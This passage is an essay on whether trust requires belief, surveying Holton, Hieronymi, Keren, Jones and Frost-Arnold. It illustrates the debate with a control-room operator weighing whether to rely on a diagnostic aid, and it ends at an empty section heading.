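# Trust as belief about trustworthiness, and what an operator must believe before relying on an AI decision aid

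## Trust, reliance and the claim that trust requires belief

Trust is an attitude people take toward those they depend on, such as a patient toward a surgeon. Philosophers broadly agree that a person who trusts risks being let down, but they disagree about what else trust involves, and one long-running dispute is whether it requires belief. On belief-based, or *doxastic*, accounts, trusting someone requires believing, roughly, that they are trustworthy. On non-doxastic accounts, a person can trust without that belief. Researchers who study how people work with machines have adopted the belief-based account to explain why people follow or ignore automated advice.

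An example from that second field helps distinguish the terms. An operator in a chemical plant's control room hears an alarm because the temperature in a tank is rising. A diagnostic aid, which compares the plant's sensor readings with the patterns of past faults, reports a stuck cooling valve as the cause. The operator can open a bypass around the valve immediately, or first send a colleague to check it, which takes ten minutes she may not have. If the actual cause is a failed pump, opening the bypass won't help and she will have lost time. The aid only makes recommendations, and the operator decides what to do.

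The aid's trustworthiness is how well it picks out the causes of alarms like this one. The operator's belief about its trustworthiness may be wrong, for instance because she happened to see the aid fail twice in her first week. Relying on the aid is an action, in this case opening the bypass. Her trust is an attitude toward the aid, and the dispute is about whether that attitude is anything more than her belief. She may think poorly of the aid and open the bypass anyway, because the tank is near its limit and opening the bypass has little downside, or she may think well of the aid and still send the colleague. Someone who records only whether she opened the bypass has therefore measured her reliance, but not her belief or her trust.

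Carolyn McLeod, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, likewise treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. A trustworthy person is competent and willing to do what others rely on her to do, and many philosophers add that she must be willing for the right sort of reason. A diagnostic aid clearly must be competent, but it is doubtful that it must also have a good motive. A definition that covers both people and diagnostic aids is that trustworthiness is the property of being competent and, where motives are relevant, suitably motivated to do what someone relies on one to do.

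Trustworthiness is also relative to a task and a person. Smart, Pickering and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Models of National Identity Systems*, a briefing for the Alan Turing Institute, point out that the soldiers of a platoon may be entirely trustworthy to one another but not to an enemy. They add that users can judge a technical system's trustworthiness only for the kinds of activity its designers built it for. The diagnostic aid, for example, may work very well on valves but very badly on pumps.

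McLeod distinguishes well-grounded trust from justified trust. Trust is well-grounded if its object is trustworthy, and justified if it is rational, for example because the person who trusts has good evidence. An operator who has watched the aid get forty alarms right in a row has justified trust in it. If a software update broke the aid last night without her knowing, her trust is still justified but no longer well-grounded.

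### Reliance, and what betrayal adds

The usual definition of reliance comes from the philosopher Richard Holton. To rely on someone to do something is to "work the supposition that she will do it into your plans", a phrase that *The Reasons of Trust* (Hieronymi, 2008) borrows from him. A supposition is weaker than a belief, so the operator who opens the bypass can act as though the valve were stuck while seriously doubting that it is. Reliance also responds to practical reasons, such as having no time to check. Trust seems not to respond to such reasons. Most philosophers think trust involves reliance, but *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* treats how it could do so as a puzzle because of this difference.

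Trust, like reliance, usually has three parts, as in "A trusts B to do X". The operator trusts the aid to name the cause of an alarm, but not to advise on unrelated matters. In *Trust and Antitrust*, the 1986 paper that started much of the modern discussion, Baier replaces the act with a thing, so that A trusts B with something A values. Her version leaves room for discretion. Parents who leave a child with a babysitter let him judge, within limits, what looking after the child requires. He would exceed those limits if he painted the nursery purple, even if he meant well. A minority of philosophers think that the simpler form, "A trusts B", is the basic one. Paul Faulkner argues, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, that an infant trusts its mother with no task in mind. This dispute matters little for decision aids, because people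 use them for particular jobs.

Baier's paper is also the source of the standard test for telling trust from mere reliance, which is whether a failure could be a betrayal or only a disappointment. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. Had he slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, as a friend does by giving away a secret. Reliance can also outlast trust. After someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, customers may keep shopping there because they have nowhere else to go, counting on new security guards to deter poisoners where they once counted on people's good will.

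"Betrayal" sounds too strong for small matters, and Hieronymi, who uses vulnerability to betrayal as her test for trust, admits that she means the word in a somewhat technical sense. The test also does not explain why some failures amount to betrayal. Baier's answer is that a person who trusts depends on the other's good will. Holton replied that a confidence trickster also depends on his victim's good will but does not trust her. Onora O'Neill's counterexample is a patient who trusts a doctor's professional judgement while knowing that the doctor finds her irritating. Katherine Hawley replaces good will with commitment. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and someone gets used to eating the leftovers, that person relies on the colleague, but the colleague cannot betray that reliance unless he has in some way committed himself to bringing lunch. An alarm clock that fails to ring does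 not seem to have betrayed anybody, so whether any of this applies to machines is a separate question.

### Two beliefs and two strengths

On the belief-based account, A trusts B to do X only if A holds a certain belief about B. According to Keren's *Trust and Belief*, this belief could be that B is trustworthy or that B will do X. People who hold one of these beliefs usually hold the other, but not always. Kant's neighbours believed that he would pass at the usual hour, but they needn't have had any opinion about whether he was trustworthy. An operator who learns that the sensor feeding an aid has failed may still believe that the aid is competent but expect it to get this alarm wrong.

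It matters which belief a philosopher says trust requires. Keren requires the belief that the trusted person is trustworthy. Hieronymi works with the prediction that the person will do what they are trusted to do, but grants in a footnote that this may be too thin, because someone who trusts a friend to turn up need not believe that the friend will turn up whatever happens.

The account also has a stronger and a weaker version. In the stronger version, trust simply *is* a belief. The political theorist Russell Hardin held this view, and Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, quotes him as calling "I believe you are trustworthy" and "I trust you" equivalent declarations. For Hardin, the belief has to concern trustworthiness in particular, because predicting what someone will do isn't enough for trust. A man may be certain that his worst enemy will use every opportunity to expose his flaws,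 but nobody would call that trust. Hardin considers people trustworthy when their own interest in keeping up a relationship leads them to take the other's interests into account. Smart and colleagues also equate trust with a belief in trustworthiness for technical systems, and they recognize that defining trust this way depends mostly on defining "trustworthy", which theorists also disagree about.

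On the weaker version, trust entails a belief and may involve more. Keren says explicitly that he defends only this version. He thinks a person who trusts must also see herself as having a reason not to take certain precautions against the other person. A convincing case of trust without belief would refute both versions, but a case of someone who believes another person is trustworthy and still does not trust them would refute only Hardin's stronger version.

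The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Jonathan Adler and Benjamin McMyler, along with Hieronymi and Keren, among those who hold that trust requires belief. McMyler writes mainly about taking a speaker's word. As Keren describes his position, a listener whom the speaker addresses has the right to refer anyone who challenges her resulting belief back to the speaker, but an eavesdropper does not. Hieronymi holds that one person trusts another to do something only to the extent that she "trustingly believes" the other will do it, and she expects some readers to call this a purist's notion. By a trusting belief, she means one that rests on particular kinds of reason.

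Hawley's account is harder to classify. In her 2014 paper, as McLeod reports it, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and that they will do it, though perhaps not because of the commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on her 2019 book, describes trust as believing in the commitment and relying on the person to meet it. Trust entails the prediction on the first wording, but on the second the only belief it entails is that a commitment exists. Someone who distrusts holds that belief too, since for Hawley distrust is believing in the commitment and declining to rely on it. Unsurprisingly, then, the encyclopedia counts hers as a sophisticated belief-based account, while Simpson groups it with non-cognitive accounts, on which trust is not judged mainly by whether it is true to the facts.

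### Outright belief and degrees of confidence

Belief can be all-or-nothing, as when someone simply believes that a shop is open, or a matter of degree. Dormandy (2020), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on trust and knowledge, sorts accounts of trust by how strong an expectation they require. The strong requirement, which she attributes to Hieronymi, Keren and McMyler, is outright belief that the other person will do what they are trusted to do. The weak requirement, which she attributes to Hardin and Hawley, is only some positive expectation, which may be as slight as a probability just above one half. Diego Gambetta's much-quoted definition treats trust as a level of subjective probability that one person assigns to another's doing a certain thing.

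Suppose the operator thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the valve is stuck, a 0.3 probability that the pump has failed, and a 0.1 probability that something else is wrong. If her supervisor asked, she would say the valve is probably stuck, but she would hardly say she believes it is. Her confidence is enough for trust under the weak requirement but not under the strong one. A researcher could ask her to rate her confidence from one to seven, but the rating alone would not settle whether she believes the valve is stuck.

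Simpson therefore separates two questions. The first is whether trust is the kind of attitude that people assess chiefly by its truth, as they assess a forecast or a hypothesis. Anyone who says yes is a cognitivist about trust. The second is whether trust is a belief, and a cognitivist can say no. The economist Partha Dasgupta, for example, requires only correct expectations about what others will do, and a person can have those without anything as firm as belief. This distinction may also explain why Hardin appears both among those who hold that trust is a belief and among those who don't. He speaks of believing that someone is trustworthy, but he places trust in a family of notions that includes "assessment" as well as belief and knowledge.

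"Expectation" is also ambiguous, as Dormandy illustrates. A woman may expect *that* her partner will wash the dishes, because he usually does when she works late, without expecting it *of* him, since it is her turn. On another night she may expect it of him, because it is his turn, but not expect that he will do it, because he forgets.

Faulkner distinguishes two kinds of trust along similar lines. Predictive trust is relying on someone to do something and believing that they will do it. If they don't, the prediction was wrong, and disappointment is the fitting response. Affective trust, the only one of the two that can be betrayed, is reliance together with the expectation that the other person ought to prove dependable and will do so for that reason.

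Predictive trust includes belief by definition, so the two sides disagree only about affective trust and about whether expecting something *of* a person requires believing that he will do it. The operator's attitude toward the diagnostic aid looks predictive. She expects that it will be right, and it would be odd for her to hold it to an obligation. The belief-based account therefore fits her case easily, though largely because belief is built into the definition of predictive trust. One could also object that her case is not trust at all. Faulkner accepts predictive trust as a kind of trust. Dormandy, following what she describes as the usual practice among philosophers, reserves the word "trust" for relationships with norms and calls the rest mere reliance. Smart and colleagues equate trust in a system with a belief about its trustworthiness, but they also quote Hardin's remark that he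 would not, in the usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton, however heavily he came to rely on it.

### Evidence and the reasons for trusting

Whether trust involves belief affects what can make trust rational. Most philosophers grant, as Hieronymi notes, that people cannot believe something for reasons they do not take to bear on its truth. So if trusting someone to do something involves believing that they will, the reasons for trusting them must be reasons to think that they will. Trust can also be worth having for other reasons, for example because a friendship needs it or a team works better with it, but on this view one person cannot trust another on a given occasion for those reasons.

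The operator's manager might tell his staff to trust the diagnostic aid because the company has paid for it and checking every diagnosis costs too much. If the belief-based account is right, these are reasons to rely on the aid but not to trust it. The staff can follow an instruction to rely on it, but they can't form a belief just because they are told to. The aid's record on past alarms would give them a reason to trust it, because that record is evidence of whether it is trustworthy.

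The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two further attractions of the account. First, it explains why trusting a source gives a person reason to believe what the source reports. If the operator believes that the aid is good at finding stuck valves, then its diagnosis is evidence that this valve is stuck. A theorist who denies that trust requires belief has to explain that reason another way. Second, the account separates trust from wishful thinking. Someone who lends £100 to a relative with a terrible record of repayment may be optimistic, but a belief theorist can say that she does not trust him to pay, because she does not believe that he will.

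Karen Jones understands trust as a kind of optimism and denies that it entails belief. She counts it as an advantage of her view that evidence does not settle whether trust is rational in the way that it settles whether a belief is rational. Keren observes that some philosophers begin with what trust is and work out what could justify it, while others begin with the apparent differences between justifying trust and justifying belief and conclude that trust cannot be belief.

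Belief theorists disagree about whether trust rests on evidence. Hieronymi suggests that it does not rest on "evidence" or probabilities, even though she thinks it requires a belief. Keren sees no need for that concession and keeps trust tied to evidence. "Trust involves belief" therefore implies "trust should follow the evidence" only if the belief is an ordinary one, which responds to track records and frequencies as other predictions do. This is easy to accept for a diagnostic aid whose right and wrong answers are logged, but much less obvious for a friend who is accused of something and asks to be believed.

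## The trust circle and whether one can trust without believing

Drama classes play a game to build trust within a group. One person stands in the middle of a circle with her eyes closed, and the others spin her around until she is disoriented. She then falls backward, with her arms down and her knees straight, for them to catch her. In his 1994 paper *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe*, Holton used this game, the trust circle, to argue that a person can trust without believing. As Hieronymi recounts the argument, the person weighs up whether to let go before she falls. She feels as though she is deciding whether to trust, and Holton accepts that she is.

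Holton says that the person falling may be very unsure that the others will catch her and still decide to trust them. But she cannot decide to believe that they will. Her reasons for falling may be that the group will work better together or that refusing would hurt people's feelings, and neither is a reason to think that anyone will catch her. If trust required that belief, she could not decide to trust for such reasons. Since it seems that she can, Holton concludes that trust does not require it. On his view, she decides to rely on the others from the "participant stance", the attitude people take toward those they hold responsible, which includes a readiness to feel gratitude or resentment. As Keren notes, Holton also holds that she cannot trust them to catch her if she believes that they won't.

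Holton's other example is a shopkeeper who learns that a new employee was convicted of petty theft. *The cognitive attitude of rational trust* (Frost-Arnold, 2012) quotes his suggestion that the shopkeeper can decide to trust the man with the till, perhaps as the best way of drawing him back into the moral community. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, meaning trust given in the hope of making the other person more trustworthy. In the usual example, from Karen Jones, parents leave the house in the care of a teenage daughter who has let them down before, hoping that their trust will eventually make her more responsible. That hope gives them a reason to leave her in charge, but it is hardly evidence that she will take care of the house this time.

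Jones also proposes, in her 1996 paper *Trust as an Affective Attitude*, that trust is an attitude other than belief. It combines optimism that another person's good will and competence will extend to her dealings with the truster, and an expectation that the thought of someone counting on her will move her directly. This optimism resembles an emotion. It draws attention to some facts and away from others, and it tends to produce beliefs without being one. Carter (2022), in *Therapeutic trust*, illustrates how a person can have optimism or belief without the other. A driver stranded on a highway may be optimistic, in that she keeps her mind on the petrol station she could walk to, without believing that she will be rescued. Someone else may believe that a borrower will return his car and still dwell on everything that could go wrong.

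However, the parents are not obviously optimistic. In a later paper, Jones describes therapeutic trust as involving the thought that the daughter *ought* to look after the house, instead of optimism that she will. Carter objects that this thought does not distinguish therapeutic trust from other trust. A man with a sore arm who trusts his friend to throw a life vest to someone who is drowning thinks the friend ought to throw it too, but his trust is not therapeutic. Parents with serious doubts can also be optimistic, for instance by remembering the times their daughter did better than they expected.

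### Falling while in doubt

Hieronymi agrees with Holton that the person in the circle can do something we can reasonably call deciding to trust, but she thinks two different things might be happening as the person hesitates.

The person may be working out what she believes. She asks herself whether she trusts the others and concludes that she does, because she thinks they will catch her. This feels like a decision because she has made up her mind, but she could not have reached this conclusion merely because it would be good for the group. She may still be afraid, as people can fear the dark in a room they know to be safe. She regards the fear as irrational and reminds herself of evidence against it, such as the fact that people play this game all the time and always catch one another. Hieronymi calls this full-fledged trust.

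Or she may be unable to reach a conclusion and have to decide whether to fall anyway. Her fear is now reasonable, because it matches her considered view of the risk. More evidence won't help, since she has already weighed what she has and is still unsure. She needs what Hieronymi calls a "backstop" reason, such as wanting to build up the group or feeling obliged to show trust. If she falls for that reason, she *entrusts* herself to the others. Hieronymi thinks this is what Holton described, and that it is less than full-fledged trust.

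Hieronymi's first argument for this ranking is about a dinner appointment. A man and a woman agree in the morning to meet at a restaurant and plan an event. Later he learns that her friends are all going to her favourite restaurant that evening to celebrate a promotion. He is no longer sure she will keep the appointment, but he goes and waits, and when she arrives he tells her about his doubts. Hieronymi expects her to be more bothered that he had doubts than impressed that he overcame them, and thinks she could rightly complain of a lack of trust. Frost-Arnold finds it just as natural for her to apologize for giving him reason to doubt and to thank him "for trusting me anyway". Hieronymi herself says that if the woman had stood him up several times before, we would probably say that he decided to trust her, because entrusting would be the most anyone could expect of him. The example shows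 that people mind being doubted by a friend, but it doesn't settle whether the man trusted her.

Hieronymi thinks people hesitate over such cases because they measure trust in two ways. On what she calls the liberal notion, a person trusts to the extent that she risks betrayal. If she tells a dangerous secret to an acquaintance she barely believes in, she trusts him a great deal. On the purist's notion, which Hieronymi favours, a person trusts only to the extent that she believes, so she trusts him very little. People use both notions in ordinary speech, so it makes sense to say that she trusted the acquaintance although she didn't really trust him.

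To support the purist, Hieronymi compares two cases in which she tells someone a secret and he gives it away. In the first she was sure he would keep it. In the second she had doubts but told him anyway, perhaps to build trust between them or because she had no better alternative. The secret, the circumstances in which he tells it and his reasons for telling it are the same in both cases, and both times he thought she trusted him fully. She still judges that she was more vulnerable to betrayal in the first case, because he betrayed her faith in him as well as revealing her secret. In the second, she says, there was less trust to betray, and she can console herself that she knew she was taking a risk.

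Carter has two replies. First, if her certainty in the first case was completely irrational, she might feel more betrayed, but he denies that an unfounded belief makes the betrayal any worse. Second, even if vulnerability to betrayal does increase with belief, trust could have other components, such as an emotional one, that make up for the missing belief in the second case. The first reply is not very damaging, since a friend can break even an irrational faith. The second is harder to answer, because the comparison shows at most that belief contributes to trust, and Jones could accept that while denying that trust requires it.

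Hieronymi's main thesis is that the more a person has to rely on reasons about the value of trusting, the less she trusts. On Hieronymi's account, if the person in the circle is convinced by the catchers' record, she has settled whether they will catch her, and so she believes that they will. If she is convinced that trusting would be good for the group, she has settled only whether trusting would be good. That may lead her to wish that she trusted them, or to fall, but it does not make her believe that they will catch her.

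Hieronymi's argument is a good explanation of why people can't simply decide to believe, but it supports a conclusion about trust only if one already measures trust by belief. On the liberal notion, any reason for running the risk is a reason for trusting, and Hieronymi admits that she has not ruled out a third notion between that one and the belief-based one. Holton's argument also depends on a choice of notion. Both philosophers agree that the person in the trust circle can choose to fall while in doubt but can't choose to believe. It follows that she trusts without believing only if choosing to fall, with a readiness to feel betrayed, is enough for trust.

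Hieronymi argues against Jones and Holton's view that trust is a distinct attitude. If trust were like hunger, which people just find themselves feeling, she doesn't see how it could be unjustified. If people could adopt it at will, as they can visualize world peace, they could adopt it insincerely, but we take people's trust to reveal what they really think of us. That leaves the possibility that people come to trust by settling some question, as they do when they form a belief or an intention. But the only questions she can find are whether the other person will come through and whether to act. Settling the first produces an ordinary belief, and settling the second produces an ordinary intention. Jones could resist the first step of this argument because, on her account, trust is a lot like fear, which can be unreasonable even though nobody chooses to feel it.

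Keren objects more directly to the optimism account with the example of Mr. Barnes, a faithful husband whose wife has always suspected him. After counselling, she acts as a trusting wife would and has come to feel optimistic about his good will. Deep down, she thinks that her optimism is unfounded and her doubts are justified. If Mr. Barnes found out, he could complain that she doesn't really trust him, and it would be odd for her to reply that she trusts him but has grave doubts about his trustworthiness. This seems right, and it means that optimism and trusting behaviour together are not enough for trust. It doesn't follow that trust requires belief, because Mrs. Barnes sides with her doubts, whereas the person in the trust circle is merely undecided.

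### Believing what a friend says

Belief theorists have a stronger case when one trusts a person to tell the truth. Hieronymi imagines a friend accused of an important, though not immoral, error. The friend says she is innocent and asks others to trust her. She wants them to believe her. It would not satisfy her if they planned on the assumption that she was innocent while privately keeping an open mind, because they would only be giving her the benefit of the doubt.

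Holton agrees that trust leads to belief here, but he thinks the trust comes first. A listener can decide to trust the friend to speak knowledgeably and sincerely without deciding to believe that she is. He then comes to believe what she says because he trusts her.

Hieronymi replies that someone in the trust circle who doubts that the others will catch her can still decide whether to fall, and a backstop reason can settle that decision. Entrusting her body to them just is deciding to fall. By contrast, a listener who doubts his friend can decide how to treat her, but he can't decide to believe her. On Holton's account, his decision to trust must therefore *cause* the belief. But suppose he decided to trust because friends should trust each other. If he realizes that his belief came from this reason, he will see that the reason has no bearing on whether she made the error and, if he is rational,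 stop believing her.

Keren develops this into two challenges for anyone who thinks trust does not involve belief. One is to explain why people who take a speaker's word *always* believe what she says. A person can fear something without believing it is dangerous, so saying that trust is like an emotion and that emotions tend to produce beliefs is not enough.

The other challenge concerns what happens when people reflect on a belief they hold on trust. In Keren's example, David believes something because Susan told him and he trusts her. He can recognize this without starting to doubt what she said. Yet people generally can't keep a belief once they conclude that its cause had nothing to do with whether it is true, so David must see some connection between his trust and the truth. If he believes that Susan is honest and knowledgeable, her word is good evidence, so the connection is obvious.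 If his trust doesn't include that belief, he needs other evidence for what she said, and then he isn't taking her word for it.

Faulkner once tried to avoid the first challenge by denying that a listener who trusts a speaker has to believe her. The listener could instead adopt a policy of treating what she says as true. But Faulkner conceded that speakers who expect trust would probably not be satisfied with this, and Keren reports that in later work Faulkner accepted the link between trusting speakers and believing them.

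The argument works for testimony, at least against the idea that a person can take someone's word for a backstop reason alone. Its implications for trusting people to do other things are less clear. Falling backward and leaving an employee with the till are actions, and people can act for reasons that can't support a belief. One could therefore say that trusting someone's word requires belief but trusting someone with a till does not. But "trust" would then refer to two rather different states, a result that belief theorists avoid.

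They have their own difficulty with testimony, though. If a listener merely calculates how likely his friend is to be telling the truth, Hieronymi says, he is treating her "like a good thermometer", and she could disappoint him but not betray him. Believing her because she is trustworthy is better but may still not be enough, since a trickster can believe his victim for the same reason. Hieronymi's tentative solution starts from how people form beliefs about their own futures. Someone who intends to go to a lecture at noon expects to be there because she has reasons to go, such as her friendship with the speaker, and not because she has studied her own habits. When a person trusts someone, Hieronymi suggests, he relies on her reasons in a similar way, above all the reason he gives her by counting on her. Hieronymi calls the suggestion sketchy, but it explains how a belief could leave someone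 open to betrayal.

### Accepting something for the sake of a plan

Frost-Arnold thinks that trust sometimes involves belief and sometimes a different attitude, acceptance. She adds two further kinds of trust that people choose for reasons other than evidence. One is coping trust, which people adopt to make life simpler or less worrying. For example, a patient facing a minor procedure hardly knows her doctor and has read that medical oversight in her area is lax. She decides to trust him because she sees that investigating him would take time and only make her anxious.

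Corrective trust is meant to make up for prejudice. Frost-Arnold borrows an example from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, a scene in the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Herbert Greenleaf, searching for his missing son, dismisses what the son's girlfriend, Marge, tells him as female intuition. Suppose he began to suspect his own sexism but couldn't tell how much it distorted his judgement. He would not have good evidence for any particular estimate of Marge's reliability, but he would have a moral reason to trust her.

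Frost-Arnold takes the notion of acceptance from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In one of his examples, three people considering building a house together agree to assume, to make planning easier, that every subcontractor will charge the top of his estimated range. None of them has to believe this, and if they had to bet on the final cost, they would use other figures. Beliefs depend mainly on evidence, are not normally under direct voluntary control, and stay the same from one setting to another. People can accept something because it is useful, and only for a particular purpose. On Frost-Arnold's account, A trusts B to do X if and only if A believes or accepts that B will do X and bases her practical reasoning on it. Even if the shopkeeper does not believe that his employee will leave the money alone, he trusts him if he runs the shop on that assumption.

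There are still limits on whom people can trust. Frost-Arnold thinks a sane person can't plan her retirement around a known con artist's honesty, because overwhelming evidence against an assumption makes it unreasonable to plan on it. She also distinguishes acceptance from pretence. A host who accepts that an accused friend is innocent just invites her to dinner, while a host who is pretending also has to plan how to hide his suspicions. She objects to Holton's description of trust as a kind of "acting-as-if", because a person could act as if she trusted a friend by telling her a secret, when her aim was to catch the friend spreading it.

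Keren objects that acceptance is tied to a context. The host could accept his friend's innocence when drawing up the guest list and tell a colleague the next morning that he doesn't know whether she is innocent. If the friend heard this, she would not think that he had trusted her. The objection is convincing where trusting means taking someone's word, but much less so in the trust circle, where a person only needs to accept for one afternoon that the others will catch her.

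Another problem is that acceptance is close to reliance, which also needs only a supposition. Frost-Arnold says that she uses "trust" loosely and that her account also covers the attitude involved in reliance. Hieronymi could agree that the shopkeeper has the attitude Frost-Arnold describes but call it entrusting, so in his case they disagree mostly about which word to use.

Carter thinks the account leaves out some cases of trust. Suppose a parent lends a teenager the car for the weekend, partly to build trust, and buys extra insurance. The parent is not planning on the car's safe return, but Carter thinks it would be strange if buying the policy ended the trust. Frost-Arnold discusses a similar case, in which a teacher invites a guest speaker but brings a film in case the speaker forgets. She counts the teacher's attitude as at best a mixture of trust and distrust. Carter answers that insurance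 only limits the damage, unlike, say, sending someone along to watch the teenager drive.

### What therapeutic trust can show

Keren doubts that therapeutic trust is a case of trust without belief. Parents who expect their daughter to respond to their trust already seem to credit her with some good will. Trust and belief also both come in degrees, so the parents may trust her a little because they believe in her a little. If they have grave doubts, perhaps they are only acting as if they trusted her.

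For a clearer case, Keren imagines Anne, who seriously doubts that her mother-in-law has good will or could ever change. Anne's husband is hurt by this and wants her to trust his mother, and Anne would like to please him. She can act as if she trusts her mother-in-law, but Keren thinks it "not at all clear" that she could come to trust her while keeping all her doubts. That is plausible, but Anne's doubts are so serious that she is close to believing her mother-in-law would let her down, and Holton already says that nobody can trust in the face of that belief. Her case therefore differs from that of the person in the circle, who is merely unsure.

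Carter assumes that therapeutic trust is trust and asks what makes it good or bad. He compares trusting to archery. A shot succeeds if it hits the target, and ordinary trust succeeds if the other person does what one trusted him to do. Therapeutic trust has the more demanding aim of building trust *through* trust that succeeds. When an owner leaves a teenager in charge of a house, this trust fails if the teenager throws a party and someone steals the silver. It also fails if he looks after the house perfectly but comes to trust the owner more only because he read false stories there about sacrifices the owner had made for him. Choosing the right task takes skill. Looking after a small cactus for a weekend is too easy to build much trust, and a job far beyond someone's abilities will probably end badly.

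Carter can therefore explain why lending a car to an unreliable teenager may be sensible for a parent who wants to build trust but foolish for one who just wants the car back. He thinks Frost-Arnold's account cannot explain this. But his explanation depends on the parent's aim, and a parent could have that aim with or without believing that the car will come back. A belief theorist could accept nearly all of Carter's account and call it an account of how to entrust things well.

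Morin-Martel, in *Full-Blooded Trust as a Respectful Attitude*, also leaves open whether trust must involve belief, but argues that belief, when present, adds a kind of respect that people earn through their character or conduct. A friend who confides in someone because she believes he is trustworthy shows him this respect, while a carefree surfer who asks strangers to watch his things simply because he would rather not worry doesn't show it to them. This may be the best explanation of the dinner case. The woman can reasonably mind that the man thought less of her than she deserved, whether or not what he did counts as trust.

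### The operator under orders

Suppose the operator doubts the diagnostic aid but obeys her manager's instruction to rely on it, and opens the bypass when it next reports a stuck valve. Keren describes a close parallel in which a captain worried about distrust in his unit orders a sergeant to act as if he trusts a certain private. The sergeant takes no precautions, but he doesn't trust the private, because he is responding to the captain's authority rather than to anything he sees in the private. By the same reasoning, the operator relies on the aid without trusting it. Hieronymi would presumably agree, except that the operator might trust the aid slightly if she had a little confidence in it.

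Those who deny that trust requires belief would mostly reach the same verdict. The operator doesn't take the participant stance toward the aid, so on Holton's account she is only relying on it. She also has none of the optimism Jones describes. On Frost-Arnold's looser use of "trust", the answer could differ, depending on how the operator plans. If she takes it as settled for this shift that the valve is stuck, and orders the parts to repair it, she trusts the aid in this sense despite her doubts. If she opens the bypass only to satisfy her manager, and has already sent a colleague to stand by the pump, she is acting as if she trusted it.

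## The shop owner's camera and why belief alone is not trust

A shop owner has to run an errand and leave an employee alone with a lot of money in the till. She believes he is honest, but before leaving she switches on the security camera to monitor him as a precaution. Keren, who invented the case, thinks it would be wrong to say that she trusts him not to steal. She seems to have belief without trust, whereas the person in the trust circle seemed to have the reverse.

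If Keren is right about the shop owner, Hardin was wrong that trust is simply a belief in someone's trustworthiness, though trust could still require that belief. Rival accounts are incomplete in the same way, because the owner could be optimistic about the employee's good will, as Jones requires, or ready to resent him if he steals, as Holton requires, and still switch on the camera.

Her behaviour needn't be irrational, since a person can be confident of something and still guard against being wrong when the stakes are high enough. Hardin could therefore reply that the owner does trust her employee and uses the camera only because there is so much money in the till. But that explanation probably wouldn't satisfy the employee if she gave it to him. It seems more accurate to say that she trusts him with an ordinary day's takings but not with this sum, even though she believes he wouldn't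 steal either.

Leaving the camera off is not enough for trust either, since the owner might be so nervous about the employee that she forgets to turn it on. She might also trust him and still turn it on, just to have a recording for training future staff. For Keren, trust depends on whether she sees a reason not to guard against him and acts on it.

### The objection from evidence

Keren uses this idea to defend the belief-based account against the objection that trust and belief respond differently to evidence. Suppose a woman trusts a friend to distribute money to the needy and then hears that he has embezzled it. She will tend to disbelieve the accusation, but, as the philosopher Judith Baker pointed out, not by weighing evidence of his honesty against evidence of the theft. Confident beliefs can also withstand contrary evidence, but usually because a lot of other evidence supports them,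 and the woman may have very little. Faulkner speaks of trust's "wilful insensitivity to the evidence". He thinks that someone who believes in a friend only when she has evidence does not actually trust him.

Trust also seems to suffer from reflection. Baier compared it to a fragile plant that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy. Someone who believes a bridge is safe will normally become surer of it after rereading the engineers' favourable reports, but a husband who spends an evening going over the evidence that his wife is faithful may well trust her less afterwards, even if all the evidence is good.

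Jones and McLeod take trust's resistance to evidence as a sign that it resembles an emotion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Baker among the opponents of belief-based accounts, but Keren notes that she responded to this resistance by suggesting that we reconsider the standards of rationality for beliefs, not by arguing that trust involves no belief.

### Reasons that exclude other reasons

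Keren's answer relies on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's concept of a *preemptive reason*, which is a reason for not acting on certain other reasons. Raz used it to explain authority. Suppose a harbour master orders a captain to stay in port, but the captain thinks the weather is good enough to sail. If the order were an ordinary reason, she would weigh it along with the others, and a good forecast and an impatient customer might outweigh it. If she accepts the harbour master's authority, she also treats the order as a reason not to act on her own view of the weather. She may still think about the weather, as long as she knows this won't affect what she does.

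Keren argues that reasons for trust have the same structure. He starts from the social theorist Jon Elster's description of trust as lowering one's guard, which means not taking precautions against someone who might let one down. As the training video shows, switching on a camera is a precaution only if one does it to guard against a risk. A reason against taking precautions is therefore a reason against acting *for a certain kind of reason*, which makes it preemptive. A trusting owner may see that the camera would make theft less likely, but her belief in the employee's honesty gives her a reason not to act on that consideration.

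The main precaution a person can take when accepting someone's word is to weigh other evidence. Keren compares two speakers, Sandy and Evelyn. Sandy asks her listeners to take her word for something, and they do. She can't then complain that, although they were correct, they should have considered all the evidence first. Evelyn only gives her listeners a good piece of evidence, so she can make that complaint. Both speakers provide evidence, but Sandy also offers her listeners a reason not to weigh the rest for themselves.

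This would explain both features that seemed to count against belief. Cameras and phone calls to the babysitter protect people largely by giving them evidence about whether someone will let them down. If a person who trusts has a reason not to take such precautions, she also has a reason not to look for that evidence or dwell on it, so she will tend to resist the evidence. And if she insists on re-examining her grounds for trust, just to be safe, she is already taking a precaution, so she is not fully trusting.

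The comparison with emotion is less helpful. Keren imagines a parent at a show who has heard her child crying but says that they can trust Sarah, the babysitter, and should stop thinking about it. The parent cites Sarah's trustworthiness as a reason to dismiss the evidence. A man who is afraid of a dog may overlook their many harmless encounters, but once reminded of them, he won't cite his fear as a reason to ignore them. People also often lose trust when they examine the evidence, while their emotions tend to persist.

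Trust still requires belief on this account, because the belief supplies the preemptive reason. The sergeant whose captain ordered him to act as if he trusted a private also had a preemptive reason, but it came from the captain's authority rather than from a belief about the private. In Keren's view, A trusts B to do X only if A believes that B is trustworthy, sees this as a reason to rely on B without taking precautions, and responds to that reason.

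One difficulty is explaining why trust does not return once someone has reflected and found her grounds good. Keren replies that trustworthy people respond partly to being trusted. If the employee learns that the owner has been going over his record, he may care less about letting her down, and she can foresee this. The reply doesn't work well for private reflection that the other person never discovers. It doesn't apply at all to a diagnostic aid, which will work equally well however often the operator reviews its record. If she reviews the record and finds it good, she should trust the aid at least as much as before.

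### Two doctors who defer to each other

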